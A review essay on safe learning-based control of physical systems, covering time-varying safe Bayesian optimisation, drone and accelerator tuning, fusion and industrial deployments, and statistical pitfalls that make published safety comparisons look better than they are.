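SafeOpt assumes that a setting's safety doesn't change, so a trial from last year counts as much as one from today. Time-varying methods rely less on older trials. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) lists the main options from ordinary Bayesian optimisation: resetting the data at regular intervals, using only recent trials, giving older trials less weight, or resetting when something seems to have changed.

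A Gaussian process can discount old trials if time is one of its inputs. Suppose the correlation between results at the same setting falls by 1% per round, the model's default prediction is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a noise-free trial gives a safety margin of 0.8. After n rounds, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ and its standard deviation is √(1 − 0.99²ⁿ). With β = 2, the lower bound is 0.51 after one round and 0.02 after seven. After eight rounds it is negative, and the setting leaves the safe set unless the search has tested it or a neighbour again.

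Li and colleagues' method, TVSafeOpt, combines a kernel of this kind with a limit on how fast the safety functions can change over time, and subtracts that change when it updates the safe set. In a simulated test, the safe region moved so far that the starting setting became unsafe. TVSafeOpt stopped classifying that setting as safe, but SafeOpt did not. On a model of three gas compressors, TVSafeOpt's safe set contained far fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but it also covered less of the truly safe region.

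The safety proof needs the same kind of knowledge as before, plus a limit, set by the user, on how fast the plant can change. If the plant changes faster than this, as when a part breaks, the guarantee no longer holds. If the user sets a very high limit to allow for such changes, the safe set may become empty, in which case the algorithm stops and the plant needs another controller.

In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) present ETSO, a method that deletes old data all at once when a result differs from the Gaussian process's prediction by more than uncertainty and noise should allow. It then switches to a backup controller and starts a new safe search from there. The theoretical threshold for this difference grows over time and could miss later changes, so they scaled it down, at the risk of some unnecessary resets.

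The researchers tuned four position-control gains on a small Crazyflie quadcopter and used the manufacturer's settings as the backup. Partway through, they weakened the controller that keeps the quadcopter level. They compared ETSO with two versions of SafeOpt, one that explored throughout and one that stopped exploring before the change and used the gains it predicted to be best.

| Method | Crashes in simulation (gains cut to 65%) | Crashes on hardware (gains cut to 40%) |
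|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, exploring throughout | 50 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| SafeOpt, exploration stopped | none | 2 of 10 |
| ETSO | none | none of 10 |

The simulation clearly shows the danger of exploring with an outdated safe set. The hardware result is weaker evidence for ETSO, because a method with a 20% chance of crashing on each run would still complete ten runs without a crash about 11% of the time. When the drone switched to a different flat path, performance barely changed, so ETSO kept its data and avoided needless work.

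ETSO's safety proof assumes that the backup is safe under all conditions, that the trigger detects every change that matters, and that the controller flying when the change happens doesn't crash. The last assumption is strong because the trigger compares a flight's result with its prediction, so the drone has to complete a flight after the change before ETSO can respond. Li and colleagues doubt the second assumption, since a trigger may not fire reliably. A drifting sensor could keep the trigger from firing at all, because the recorded performance could stay good while the real level slowly rises.

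### Policies that keep learning

A neural network that adapts to new conditions can lose what it learned under the old ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied whether policies also forget their safety limits. In two simulated tests, a running robot lost or regained legs every million time steps, while its speed limit stayed the same. In a third, a robot arm had to switch between closing a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer without knocking over a coffee mug.

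They compared ordinary, constrained and continual learning methods, and two of their own. One of these, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward. After each task, it also estimates how strongly each network weight influences the policy's choices and penalises later changes to the influential ones. The table shows averages over five seeds and all tasks for one of the running robots and for the arm.

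| Method | Runner: reward | Runner: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2,079 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 1,488 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

No method stayed safe, performed well and reliably retained what it had learned. Violations rose after changes even though the limits stayed the same. On the arm, CPO's violations jumped when the button task first appeared and again when it returned. Safe EWC avoided those jumps but completed only 14% of its tasks, and the arm has fewer chances to knock over the mug if it seldom reaches for the button.

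Safe EWC did better on the running robots. Its lower cost in the table could be chance, because results varied widely between seeds, but on the other running robot its cost was less than half that of the next best method. The second method made it easier for the network to change weights associated with past violations. This hardly reduced the cost, so forgetting unsafe behaviour doesn't seem to be enough to produce safe behaviour.

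These tests were easier than running a real plant because the algorithms knew when each change happened. However, they also included the sudden loss of a leg, which is a more severe change than most machines face. Coursey and colleagues treated the limits as soft, meaning they tried to reduce violations during adaptation but still accepted some. They list as an open problem how a policy can adapt without ever breaking a limit.

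### Freezing the controller

A frozen controller has a large practical advantage because it is the same one that engineers tested, whereas each update to a learning controller produces a new one with no operating record. But a frozen controller can fail when the plant changes by more than the controller's margin allows, as two of Holzapfel and colleagues' ten hardware runs with exploration stopped suggest.

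The designer can partly choose the size of that margin. With a frozen gain of 0.46, control of the delayed tank stays stable until the pump becomes more than twice as strong, whereas with a gain of 0.9 it becomes unstable if the pump gets 12% stronger. If accepting a modest loss of performance leaves enough margin for every change the plant is likely to undergo, there is little reason to accept the risks of learning in operation.

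If a plant wears slowly, engineers can collect data without changing the controller, retrain it away from the plant, test the new version and install it during maintenance, keeping the old one as a backup. They should also repeat the tests after repairs. Between updates the plant runs with a slightly outdated controller, which is tolerable if wear takes months.

Retraining during maintenance is too slow for a robot that picks up a heavy load or a drone that loses part of a propeller. If no single controller copes with all such conditions, part of the control system has to adapt during operation. The evidence favours restricting that adaptation to a few gains with fixed limits, pausing it when the data are uninformative, and keeping a tested backup that doesn't depend on what the controller has learned. Even then, the controller in use when the plant changes has to keep the plant safe until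 the backup takes over.

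## What has been shown on real machines and plants

Most researchers who tune controllers on hardware with Bayesian optimisation don't use a safe method. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies, published up to 2025, in which every trial ran on a physical machine. Fifty-seven used the plain method, which minimises a cost function within a fixed range of settings. Sixteen used safe exploration, ten learned an unknown constraint while tolerating violations, and five learned from crashes. Three studies are counted twice because they had both an unknown constraint and crashes, so the algorithm itself dealt with limits or failures in 28 of the 110 studies, about a quarter.

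Matching the review's list of methods against its list of applications gives the following counts.

| Application | Studies | Safe exploration | Unknown constraints or crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and other locomotion | 28 | 2 | 3 |
| Laboratory demonstrators | 26 | 6 | 3 |
| Robot manipulation | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Medical | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Industrial | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Automotive | 5 | 1 | 0 |
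| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 |

(Two studies appear in two rows each. The categories are a little rough, since locomotion includes a laser-plasma accelerator.)

Safe exploration was most common in industry, where 5 of the 11 studies used it. These studies cover systems such as motor drives and precision stages for making semiconductors. The laboratory demonstrators include pendulums and quadrotors, such as the drones that Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned with SafeOpt. Stenger and colleagues say that researchers mainly use these machines to show that a new method works on hardware in principle.

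None of the 17 medical studies used safe exploration, although many of them tuned exoskeletons or artificial legs on people. This can be reasonable, because the plain method assumes that every setting in the range is permissible, and an engineer can often choose the range to make this true. If an exoskeleton's motor can't produce a harmful torque at any setting in the range, the search doesn't need to discover a torque limit. In practice, safety often depends on a range that somebody chose before the first trial. No theorem covers that choice, and a cautious range may exclude the best controller.

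The review counts publications, so it can't give an accident rate. It drew mainly on leading control and robotics journals and conferences, where papers usually present methods that work. Suppose 100 teams try a method and 30 of them damage their machines. If half of the successful teams publish but only a tenth of the others do, 3 of the 38 published papers will report damage, which makes the damage rate look like 8% instead of 30%. Successes also go unpublished, because a manufacturer that tunes its machines this way every day has little reason to write about it.

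### Both methods on one accelerator

*Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* (Kaiser, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on ARES, an electron accelerator at the DESY research centre in Hamburg. Five magnets focus and steer the beam onto a screen, where a camera measures its horizontal and vertical position and size. An operator chooses a target for each of these four numbers, and the algorithm adjusts the magnets to match them. The error is the average of the four differences between measurement and target. Neither algorithm has data on how the beam enters this part of the accelerator or how far the magnets are misaligned.

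The reinforcement learning policy was a small network that took the current beam, the magnet settings and the target as input and output changes to the settings. It trained for six million steps in a fast simulator with randomised beams and misalignments, and was not trained further on the real machine. Bayesian optimisation had no prior training. It started each task with five random trials, built its Gaussian process from scratch, and at the end returned to the best settings it had found.

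The team ran 300 tasks in simulation and repeated 22 of them on the accelerator over nine days. For each real task, they ran the two algorithms back to back to keep conditions as similar as possible. A run succeeded if the error fell below 40 micrometres, which is twice the screen's measurement accuracy.

| Test | Method | Median final error | Successful runs | Median steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
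| Simulation | Reinforcement learning | 4 µm | 92% | 7 |
| Simulation | Bayesian optimisation | 45 µm | 43% | 40 |
| Simulation, beam aligned first | Reinforcement learning | 4 µm | 95% | 6 |
| Simulation, beam aligned first | Bayesian optimisation | 23 µm | 85% | 33 |
| Real accelerator, beam aligned first | Reinforcement learning | 24 µm | 55% | 12 |
| Real accelerator, beam aligned first | Bayesian optimisation | 44 µm | 45% | 45 |

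The reinforcement learning policy was much faster than Bayesian optimisation, both in simulation and on the real machine. It also reached comparable beams faster than expert human operators did. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain on the real machine, where it beat Bayesian optimisation in only 13 of 22 tasks, compared with 96% of tasks in simulation. If the two methods were equally accurate, the policy would still win 13 or more of 22 tasks about a quarter of the time by chance. The weaker result is partly due to the screen used to measure the beam, which can't resolve the few micrometres that separated good results from excellent ones in simulation.

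Kaiser and colleagues write that Bayesian optimisation performed almost identically in simulation and reality, while the policy got worse. But they compare the real runs with the first simulation, in which nobody had aligned the beam. On the real machine they aligned it at the start of each day, because Bayesian optimisation needs to see the beam on the screen to learn anything useful. In the simulation with an aligned beam, its median error was 23 µm, so on the real accelerator the error roughly doubled. It also had only 75 steps there instead of 150, which probably explains some of the difference. (The policy had 50.)

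The policy used in the 22 real runs had also been selected from several. Many earlier policies did well in the simulator, but some of them didn't work at all on the accelerator. Bayesian optimisation had the same problem to a lesser degree. Versions that explored little did better in simulation but failed on the machine, because they moved towards settings that had looked good only because of measurement noise. Most other versions transferred to the machine with little effort.

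Faulty information also affects the two methods differently. When the beam misses the screen, the camera's measurements are wrong. The policy usually brought the beam back within a few steps, presumably because it could roughly infer the beam's position from the magnet settings alone, while Bayesian optimisation took many arbitrary steps to find it again. But the policy relies on correctly calibrated magnets and may fail if the calibration is far off. A wrong calibration hardly matters for Bayesian optimisation, because it learns the effect of each setting from scratch.

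Bayesian optimisation made abrupt changes more often, and these sometimes caused glitches in the magnets' power supplies. The magnets also retain some magnetisation, so going back to an earlier setting doesn't restore exactly the same beam. When Bayesian optimisation returned to its best settings, the error had shifted by a median of 11 µm and in one case by 42 µm, enough to turn a success into a failure.

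With either algorithm's final settings, the beam was never worse than at the start, but this result is little evidence of how the beam behaved during the trials along the way. Neither algorithm had a safety constraint, though both worked within a limited range of magnet settings and changed them by at most a tenth of that range per step.

Kaiser and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning for a task that recurs often on a stable machine, when a fast simulator exists and the operator has months for engineering. They prefer Bayesian optimisation for a new or modified accelerator, or a task that will come up only a few times. Old measurements can narrow the gap in speed between the two methods. In simulation, 100 measurements from a similar task helped Bayesian optimisation considerably, while the reinforcement learning policy was trained for six million steps.

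### Tuning an accelerator that can shut itself down

A bad setting has more serious consequences at HIPA, a proton accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland with a beam power of 1.3 megawatts. Stray protons can damage the machine, so an *interlock* stops the beam automatically when a monitor's reading exceeds its limit, and restarting takes time. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) wanted to reduce beam losses without triggering the interlock.

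Their search uses Gaussian process bounds to decide which settings are safe, as SafeOpt does, but it searches along one line at a time instead of considering all settings at once. It explores a small region around the best setting so far, uses those trials to estimate the most promising direction, and then searches along that line. In the main version, each step covers at most a tenth of the permitted range, because the accelerator's feedback systems have difficulty following larger jumps.

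HIPA has 224 signals that can stop the beam. The search modelled each one and required its predicted worst value to stay at least 10% below the limit. Where a signal had a separate warning level, Kirschner and colleagues used that as the limit, which left some room for mistakes.

The researchers started with a weak beam, five magnets and settings they had deliberately made worse. They then moved to full production current and all 16 magnets in that part of the accelerator.

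| Test | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weak beam | Nelder–Mead, a classical search | Interlock at step 12 |
| Weak beam | Bayesian optimisation without constraints | Interlock at step 19 |
| Weak beam | CMA-ES, an evolutionary search | Exceeded a warning level, no interlock |
| Weak beam | Safe Bayesian optimisation | No interlock |
| Full current | CMA-ES | Interlock ended the run after 50 steps |
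| Full current | Safe search, one magnet at a time | Interlock ended the run after 110 steps |
| Full current | Safe search, estimated best direction | No interlock in two runs |

A method designed to be safe tripped the interlock at full current. Those runs used an earlier configuration with no safety margin, and the search modelled only the signal closest to its limit instead of all 224. When the settings change, a different signal can become the closest, which puts a sharp bend in the modelled curve that a smooth Gaussian process fits badly. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that either this poor fit or a noisy reading very near the limit caused the interlock to trip.

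The study recommends a larger margin and shorter length scales. These settings worked in the test with the weak beam, but losses are lower when the beam is weak, so the limits were further away. The two successful runs at full current used the old configuration, so the study does not show how the recommended settings would perform at that current.

The interlock also stopped the beam before the computer had recorded a measurement, so these failures left the search without a score.

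The same group tuned SwissFEL, a *free-electron laser* that sends fast electrons through rows of magnets to produce very short X-ray pulses. To make the pulses as strong as possible, they adjusted ten target positions for the electron beam. (A figure caption gives 24, but the abstract gives a maximum of 16 tuned values, so ten is probably right.) Electrons that stray from the beam can slowly demagnetise the magnets, so the search included a limit on electron losses, measured by 16 monitors.

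All three algorithms in this test reached a similar pulse energy. The safe search with small steps kept the pulses steadiest during tuning, which matters if other scientists are using the X-rays at the time. Kirschner and colleagues observed no losses during the optimisation, so the limit was never tested. The test is therefore good evidence of smooth tuning but almost no evidence of safe exploration.

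### Fusion plasmas

A *tokamak* is a fusion machine that uses a ring-shaped magnetic field to hold a plasma, which is a very hot, electrically charged gas. Disturbances in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center announced that a reinforcement learning policy had controlled the shape of the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The policy learned in a simulator and then directly commanded the voltages of TCV's 19 magnetic control coils.

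Later work on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, mostly concerns heating and instabilities. One target is the *tearing mode*, an instability that breaks up the magnetic field lines and can end the reaction. According to NEI Magazine's *Researchers use AI to stabilise nuclear fusion reactions*, a model trained only on past experiments could forecast tearing modes up to 300 milliseconds ahead, which gave the controller enough time to change the operating conditions and avoid them.

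Most of these early systems were stand-alone demonstrations (Nuclear News, *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models*, 2026). *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a common framework called PACMAN and five experiments that used it. Only one used reinforcement learning. The others combined a learned model with a conventional rule or optimiser, or just made predictions. One controller, for instance, uses a rule that an engineer can check by reading it. It redirects one microwave beam when the predicted probability of a tearing mode passes 10%, and a second beam when the probability passes 20%.

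Before the experiment, the reinforcement learning controller was trained in a simulator to make the plasma pressure follow a target and to create a layer inside the plasma that heat crosses slowly. Every 50 milliseconds, it read profiles of the plasma's temperature and magnetic field and set the power of the particle beams and microwaves that heat the plasma. It had full control of this power within fixed limits.

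PACMAN puts several checks around whatever model is running:

- If a measurement fails a test, for example because it is too old or shows an impossible temperature, the models and controllers that need it don't run.
- If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same equipment, PACMAN sends neither and informs the operators.
- Every command has a minimum and a maximum, and the tokamak's lower-level software has many limits of its own.

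When either of the first two checks finds a problem, PACMAN takes no action. Rothstein and colleagues admit that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest adding a planned shutdown sequence. Unlike the safety filters described earlier, PACMAN detects some faults but has no backup controller of its own to take over.

Human operators react too slowly to provide protection during a fusion experiment, so automatic limits have to do it. In gHale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026), Rothstein says that a focused operator takes on the order of seconds to respond, while PACMAN typically completes a cycle in about 20 milliseconds. Operators choose the goals before an experiment and study the data afterwards. PACMAN is also too slow for some faults, such as a sudden vertical movement of the plasma, which can develop in under a millisecond.

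For the reinforcement learning experiment, Rothstein and colleagues show the signals from one plasma discharge and refer to a separate paper for the results. They don't compare the learned controller with a conventional one or say how many attempts failed. The five experiments show that learned controllers can run on a large tokamak in real time with limits placed on them, but not how often such a controller loses the plasma.

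### Cooling buildings and data centres

Cooling is much slower than tokamak control. In Google's data centres, DeepMind's system collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicted the effect of possible settings and chose the one expected to use the least energy within the safety limits. The local control system verified the choice before carrying it out. With five minutes between decisions, an operator has time to notice a bad command and cancel it, which is impossible at a tokamak. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepMind's system and several later ones.

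DeepMind and Google later tested reinforcement learning on the cooling systems of two other facilities and cut energy use by about 9% at one and 13% at the other. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute developed a similar system for rooms full of telephone and network equipment. Pilot tests at small data centres showed a reduction of almost 12% in annual electricity use.

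A much larger figure comes from a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe. Engineers built a simulator of the building, adjusted it to match real energy data and trained the policies in it. The policies took over the heating and ventilation in 2020 and reportedly cut spending on them by 54% without making the building less comfortable. The result is striking because the building already used little energy and had modern controls. But spending also depends on energy prices and the weather, and Su and colleagues don't say how the comparison allowed for either.

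The people who built these systems also measured the savings. Google has good reason to want accurate figures for its own electricity bill, but a company that hopes to sell a controller has an interest in reporting a large saving. The figures are also weak evidence of reliability, because a cooling system could use 13% less energy over a year and still let a server room overheat one afternoon.

Su and colleagues don't separate ordinary from safe reinforcement learning in their list of deployments. They argue that any method in practical use must already follow safe principles and avoid violations. It is reasonable to expect this of a careful operator, but they are assuming that deployed methods avoid violations, which would have to be demonstrated with a safety record.

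### Power stations

DeepThermal, a system for coal-fired power stations, learned entirely from recorded data. Su and colleagues report that its developers used one to two years of operating records from more than 800 sensors. They also report that it optimised about 100 control variables, far more than in most of the Bayesian optimisation studies. Its training used a Lagrangian method, which limited constraint violations on average. Four large power stations in China have installed DeepThermal.

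The published experiments lasted between an hour and an hour and a half. At three power levels, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48%. Even half a percent is worth having in a large power station, because it burns so much coal. But these gains are relative to the efficiency at the start of each test, so changes in the coal or the demand for steam, rather than the policy, could have caused them. Alternating hourly between the policy and the old controller would have been a more convincing test.

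An hour is also too short to reveal slow damage, since deposits or corrosion in a boiler can take months to build up.

Siemens Energy and DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water utility, developed a controller for gas turbines that combines reinforcement learning with a detailed simulation of the turbine. It adjusts the temperature at the turbine inlet and runs on four turbines. Su and colleagues mention potentially lower emissions and a reduction in outages of about 25%, but the 25% is what the developers expect upgrades to make possible, so it isn't yet evidence about how reliably the controller works.

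### A chemical plant in Japan

In March 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced that a reinforcement learning controller had run a distillation column at a JSR plant for 35 days in a row. The column separates liquids by boiling them, and operators had previously adjusted its valves by hand. In 2023 ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, adopted the controller for regular use.

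The 35-day run was more than 500 times as long as the tests at the coal-fired power stations. That was long enough to expose the controller to many ordinary disturbances, but not to a full year of weather or much wear. Yokogawa sells the system, so the announcement is a supplier's account of its own product, even if the customer, ENEOS Materials, put its name to it. ENEOS Materials' decision to keep using the controller is better evidence, because the company would bear much of the loss from a failure.

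### Power grids

Research on power grids has mostly been done in simulation. Su and colleagues list deployments that include gas turbines, coal-fired boilers and cooling systems, but no field trial on a transmission or distribution grid. A bad command on a grid can affect more people than a fault in one building's cooling, because it can cut off power to many customers at once.

Reinforcement learning is also poorly suited to some grid tasks. Protective relays have to isolate a fault within milliseconds, wherever it occurs and whatever its type, and no training run is certain to include every possible fault. Extreme weather is rare, so the records contain few examples of the conditions in which a reliable controller matters most. Size is another difficulty, since some simulations of the grid serving eastern North America have more than 60,000 connection points, each with its own limits.

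For critical dispatch decisions, Su and colleagues recommend conventional optimisation with an explicit model of the grid, because it gives firmer assurance that the limits will hold. They suggest trying reinforcement learning first in buildings and *microgrids* (small local networks), then extending it to regional grids after gaining enough experience from those pilots.

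## How published comparisons can overstate safety

Most evidence that one safe learning method is safer than another comes from simulated tests, usually run by the people who proposed one of the methods. The figures are rarely wrong, but they depend on what the researchers chose to count, which competing methods they included and how they averaged the results. Even when made honestly, these choices can make a small or non-existent gain in safety look impressive.

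### Counting violations only after training

Papers often report only the finished policy's cost and leave out the violations during training.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured both. CRAX is a set of eight simulated tasks, such as pushing a block past hazards or running without breaking a speed limit. It runs on graphics processors, which made it affordable to train each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds. As in the Safety Gym experiments, a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. For violations along the way, the measure is

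cumulative violation = (average over training of max(C − d, 0)) / d,

where C is the policy's average cost per episode at a given point in training and d is the budget. A method that never exceeds the budget scores 0. If the cost starts at 125, falls steadily to 25 by the middle of training and stays there, the average excess is 25 and the score is 1.

Tomilin and colleagues measured reward and budget violations throughout training for four methods at the easiest of three difficulty levels. One of them, P3O, keeps raising its penalty on cost for as long as the policy is over budget. It learned fastest on average, with a reward over the whole of training that averaged 59% of the best final reward, compared with 51% for PPO with a multiplier and 48% for PPO with a PID multiplier. But P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on five of the six tasks where any method exceeded the budget.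 No method exceeded it on the other two tasks.

A final score can leave out violations during training, as the task with the speed limit shows. P3O's finished policy had a cost of 19.3, well within the budget, but during training its cost per episode exceeded the budget by an average of more than the budget itself. Training lasted 500 million steps, or 250,000 episodes of 2,000 steps each, so P3O ran up more than 6 million units of cost above what the budget allowed. Of the four methods, only FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can change the policy, stayed within the budget throughout training, but it barely learned to run.

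Because the measure divides violations by the length of training, a team that trains for twice as long can halve its score without preventing any violations, if they all happen early. Anyone paying for repairs also needs to know the total number of violations.

### Too few seeds

*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) describes training one algorithm repeatedly on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed, and then averaging the runs in two random groups of five. The two learning curves could differ so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms. A published comparison using five runs per method could therefore report an improvement that came only from the choice of seeds.

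Henderson, Islam and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), called for many runs with different random seeds, significance tests and full reporting of settings. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues argued that papers with few runs should report intervals rather than single averages.

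CRAX gives an idea of how many seeds are enough. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the first two, three, five and more seeds. The average interval was ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. On the three most variable tasks, it was still about ±30% with ten seeds, because a run occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

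A narrow interval from a few seeds can also occur by chance. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A reader could not have detected this from the three-seed results alone.

### One benchmark

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried to make simulated driving safer with CLIP, a ready-made model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. They started from PPO with a multiplier and gave the policy a small bonus when the picture matched descriptions of safe driving. They called an episode a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the budget of 25.

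Their main benchmark was MetaDrive, a driving simulator, in three settings with progressively denser traffic and larger maps. They also used Bullet Safety-Gym, in which a car has to reach a goal among obstacles.

| Test | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
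| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet Safety-Gym | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

A paper that reported only the Hard results would have made CLIP look clearly successful, since nine of the ten seeds had fewer catastrophes with it. On Bullet, CLIP brought no detectable gain, doing better than the ordinary method in four of the six pairs of runs and worse in two. On Easy, it more than doubled the catastrophe rate.

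Even the Hard result depends heavily on the choice of seeds. With only seeds 42, 123 and 456, the ones used on Easy, the catastrophe rate would have fallen by 18.7 percentage points instead of 12.2. With seeds 42, 789 and 2718, it would have risen from 21.3% to 28.0%. In Tetteh and Fleming's second set of five runs, which used the same settings, the catastrophe rate on Hard was 27.6%, much closer to the ordinary method's 31.6%. They consider the direction of the effect detectable but its size imprecise, which seems right.

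Each training run counts as one observation in the table's intervals. Each method had 500 test episodes on Hard, but these came from only ten policies, and episodes driven by the same policy tend to be similar. Treating all 500 as independent would give an interval of about −17.5 to −6.9, little more than half as wide as the one in the table.

Three runs per method are too few for almost any firm conclusion. Six runs can be divided between two methods, three each, in 20 ways, so even if every run of the new method beats every run of the old one, an exact one-sided test gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. The same limit applies to evidence of harm. The interval for Easy excludes zero, but Tetteh and Fleming note that the sample is too small for an exact test to confirm the harm.

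The hope was that CLIP would give early warning of collisions. On a simulated racetrack, none of its scores rose before contact, and whether they do so on MetaDrive was not measured. Nobody knows, then, why the method helped on Hard, so it is difficult to predict where else it would help.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

Several known codebases included a search for the best random seed, according to the 2017 reproducibility study. *Let's Play Again* (2019) calls the general problem *multiple comparisons*: if researchers try enough seeds, one seed will do well by luck, and reporting that result overstates the method's performance.

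The same thing can happen within a single run. Training software saves copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, and researchers may report the one with the best score. Suppose there are 50 checkpoints, each with a true cost of 30 per episode, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 6. The lowest of the 50 measurements will be about 16.5 on average, far below a budget of 25. Researchers can still choose a checkpoint this way if they then test it on fresh episodes, which in this example would give a cost of about 30. Stenger and colleagues similarly warn that the lowest cost observed in a noisy Bayesian optimisation search may be an outlier.

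Always using the last checkpoint avoids selecting the best-performing one, but the result then depends on chance. Tetteh and Fleming recorded costs on the racetrack both at the end of training and as an average over the last ten rounds.

| Method | Runs | Cost at the end | Average over last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 2 | 20.9 | 41.4 |
| PPO with a multiplier and CLIP | 5 | 22.4 | 22.5 |
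| PPO with a PID multiplier | 3 | 22.8 | 22.3 |
| CPO | 2 | 23.0 | 26.5 |

PPO with a multiplier has the lowest cost in one column and by far the highest in the other. A paper could honestly report either column, but only one shows that the method exceeds its budget.

### Rivals with worse settings

Researchers usually spend weeks on their new method but run the competing methods with default settings. In CRAX, the default for PPO's clip parameter, which limits how much an update can change the policy's choices, was 0.3. Lowering it to 0.1 changed the reward for pushing a block as follows.

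| Method | Reward, clip 0.3 | Reward, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS (does not use the parameter) | 50.3 | – |

These are averages over three seeds, and the cost was close to 25 in every case. FOCOPS is clearly the best method with the default of 0.3, but changing that one number makes it the worst, and none of the other settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried brought it above 72 on this task. Their main comparison keeps the default, so FOCOPS ranks first on this task, but that ranking is fragile.

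The choice of baseline can also reverse a safety result. On the racetrack, Tetteh and Fleming had two versions of PPO with a multiplier and no CLIP. The new method's catastrophe rate was 8.0%. This was more than three times the 2.5% rate of the version with matching settings, but less than half the 18.3% rate of the other version, which had a quarter as many updates per batch and different seeds. The matched version is the fairer comparison, but it had only two runs, and Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the test is uninformative about safety.

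Accidents can also make a rival method look worse than it is. One of the three runs of another variant had saved only its untrained starting policy. Including that run would have raised the variant's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1. Tetteh and Fleming noticed the error and left the run out, but if they had missed it, readers could not have detected it from a results table with one number per method.

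### Tests that suit the method

Researchers often test new Bayesian optimisation methods on functions generated at random from a Gaussian process. Stenger and colleagues call this test a *within-model comparison* when the optimiser uses the same kernel and length scale that generated the functions. This is a reasonable way to compare acquisition functions, because it removes other sources of error. But it also removes the error that makes safe searches fail on real machines, where nobody knows the right length scale.

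The problem extends beyond Gaussian processes. Fiedler and colleagues took LoSBO's slope limit from the test functions themselves, and Yun and colleagues gave their safety filter the simulator's exact equations. Adding realistic errors to these inputs and counting the safety violations would be a more informative test.

The MetaDrive evaluation had a less obvious flaw, which was that all its test scenarios came from the training pool. The pool contained 10,000 traffic scenarios, numbered from 0, and Tetteh and Fleming requested scenarios 10,000 to 10,049 for testing. The software divided each number by 10,000 and used the remainder, so the policies drove scenarios 0 to 49. Tetteh and Fleming therefore present their results as performance on familiar conditions.

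Some tests are so easy that an algorithm can pass them without taking safety into account. On two of the CRAX tasks, at the easiest level, unconstrained PPO also finished within the budget, with costs of 20.2 and 15.0, even though it ignored the cost completely. Passing these tasks therefore does not show that a method can respect a limit, and readers would not see this if the comparison left out the unconstrained algorithm.

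### Safety by doing almost nothing

A controller can keep its safety costs low by doing very little. At the hardest level of one CRAX task, a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet on the ground. Five of the seven constrained methods kept their costs below 2, well within the budget, but earned rewards between 0.0 and 0.1, compared with 15.6 for unconstrained PPO.

All five count as safe in the summary table. The safe method with the highest reward gets a win, so one of P3O's eight wins is for a reward of 0.1.

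On the racetrack, no policy completed any of the seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Methods with higher costs had mostly just driven further. This lack of progress was hard to see in the training records because the recorded reward included the CLIP bonus, which a car could collect while hardly moving. The new method's recorded reward was 31.8, but it fell to 0.06 in a test without the bonus.

Inactivity may also explain part of the improvement on MetaDrive Hard. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. Excluding those episodes, I calculate a catastrophe rate of about 27% with CLIP and 33% without it, which narrows the gap from 12 percentage points to 6. This suggests that up to half of the gain could come from cars that barely drove, although the calculation is rough because it discards only safe episodes, some of which may have involved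 sensible caution.

### Percentages and averages

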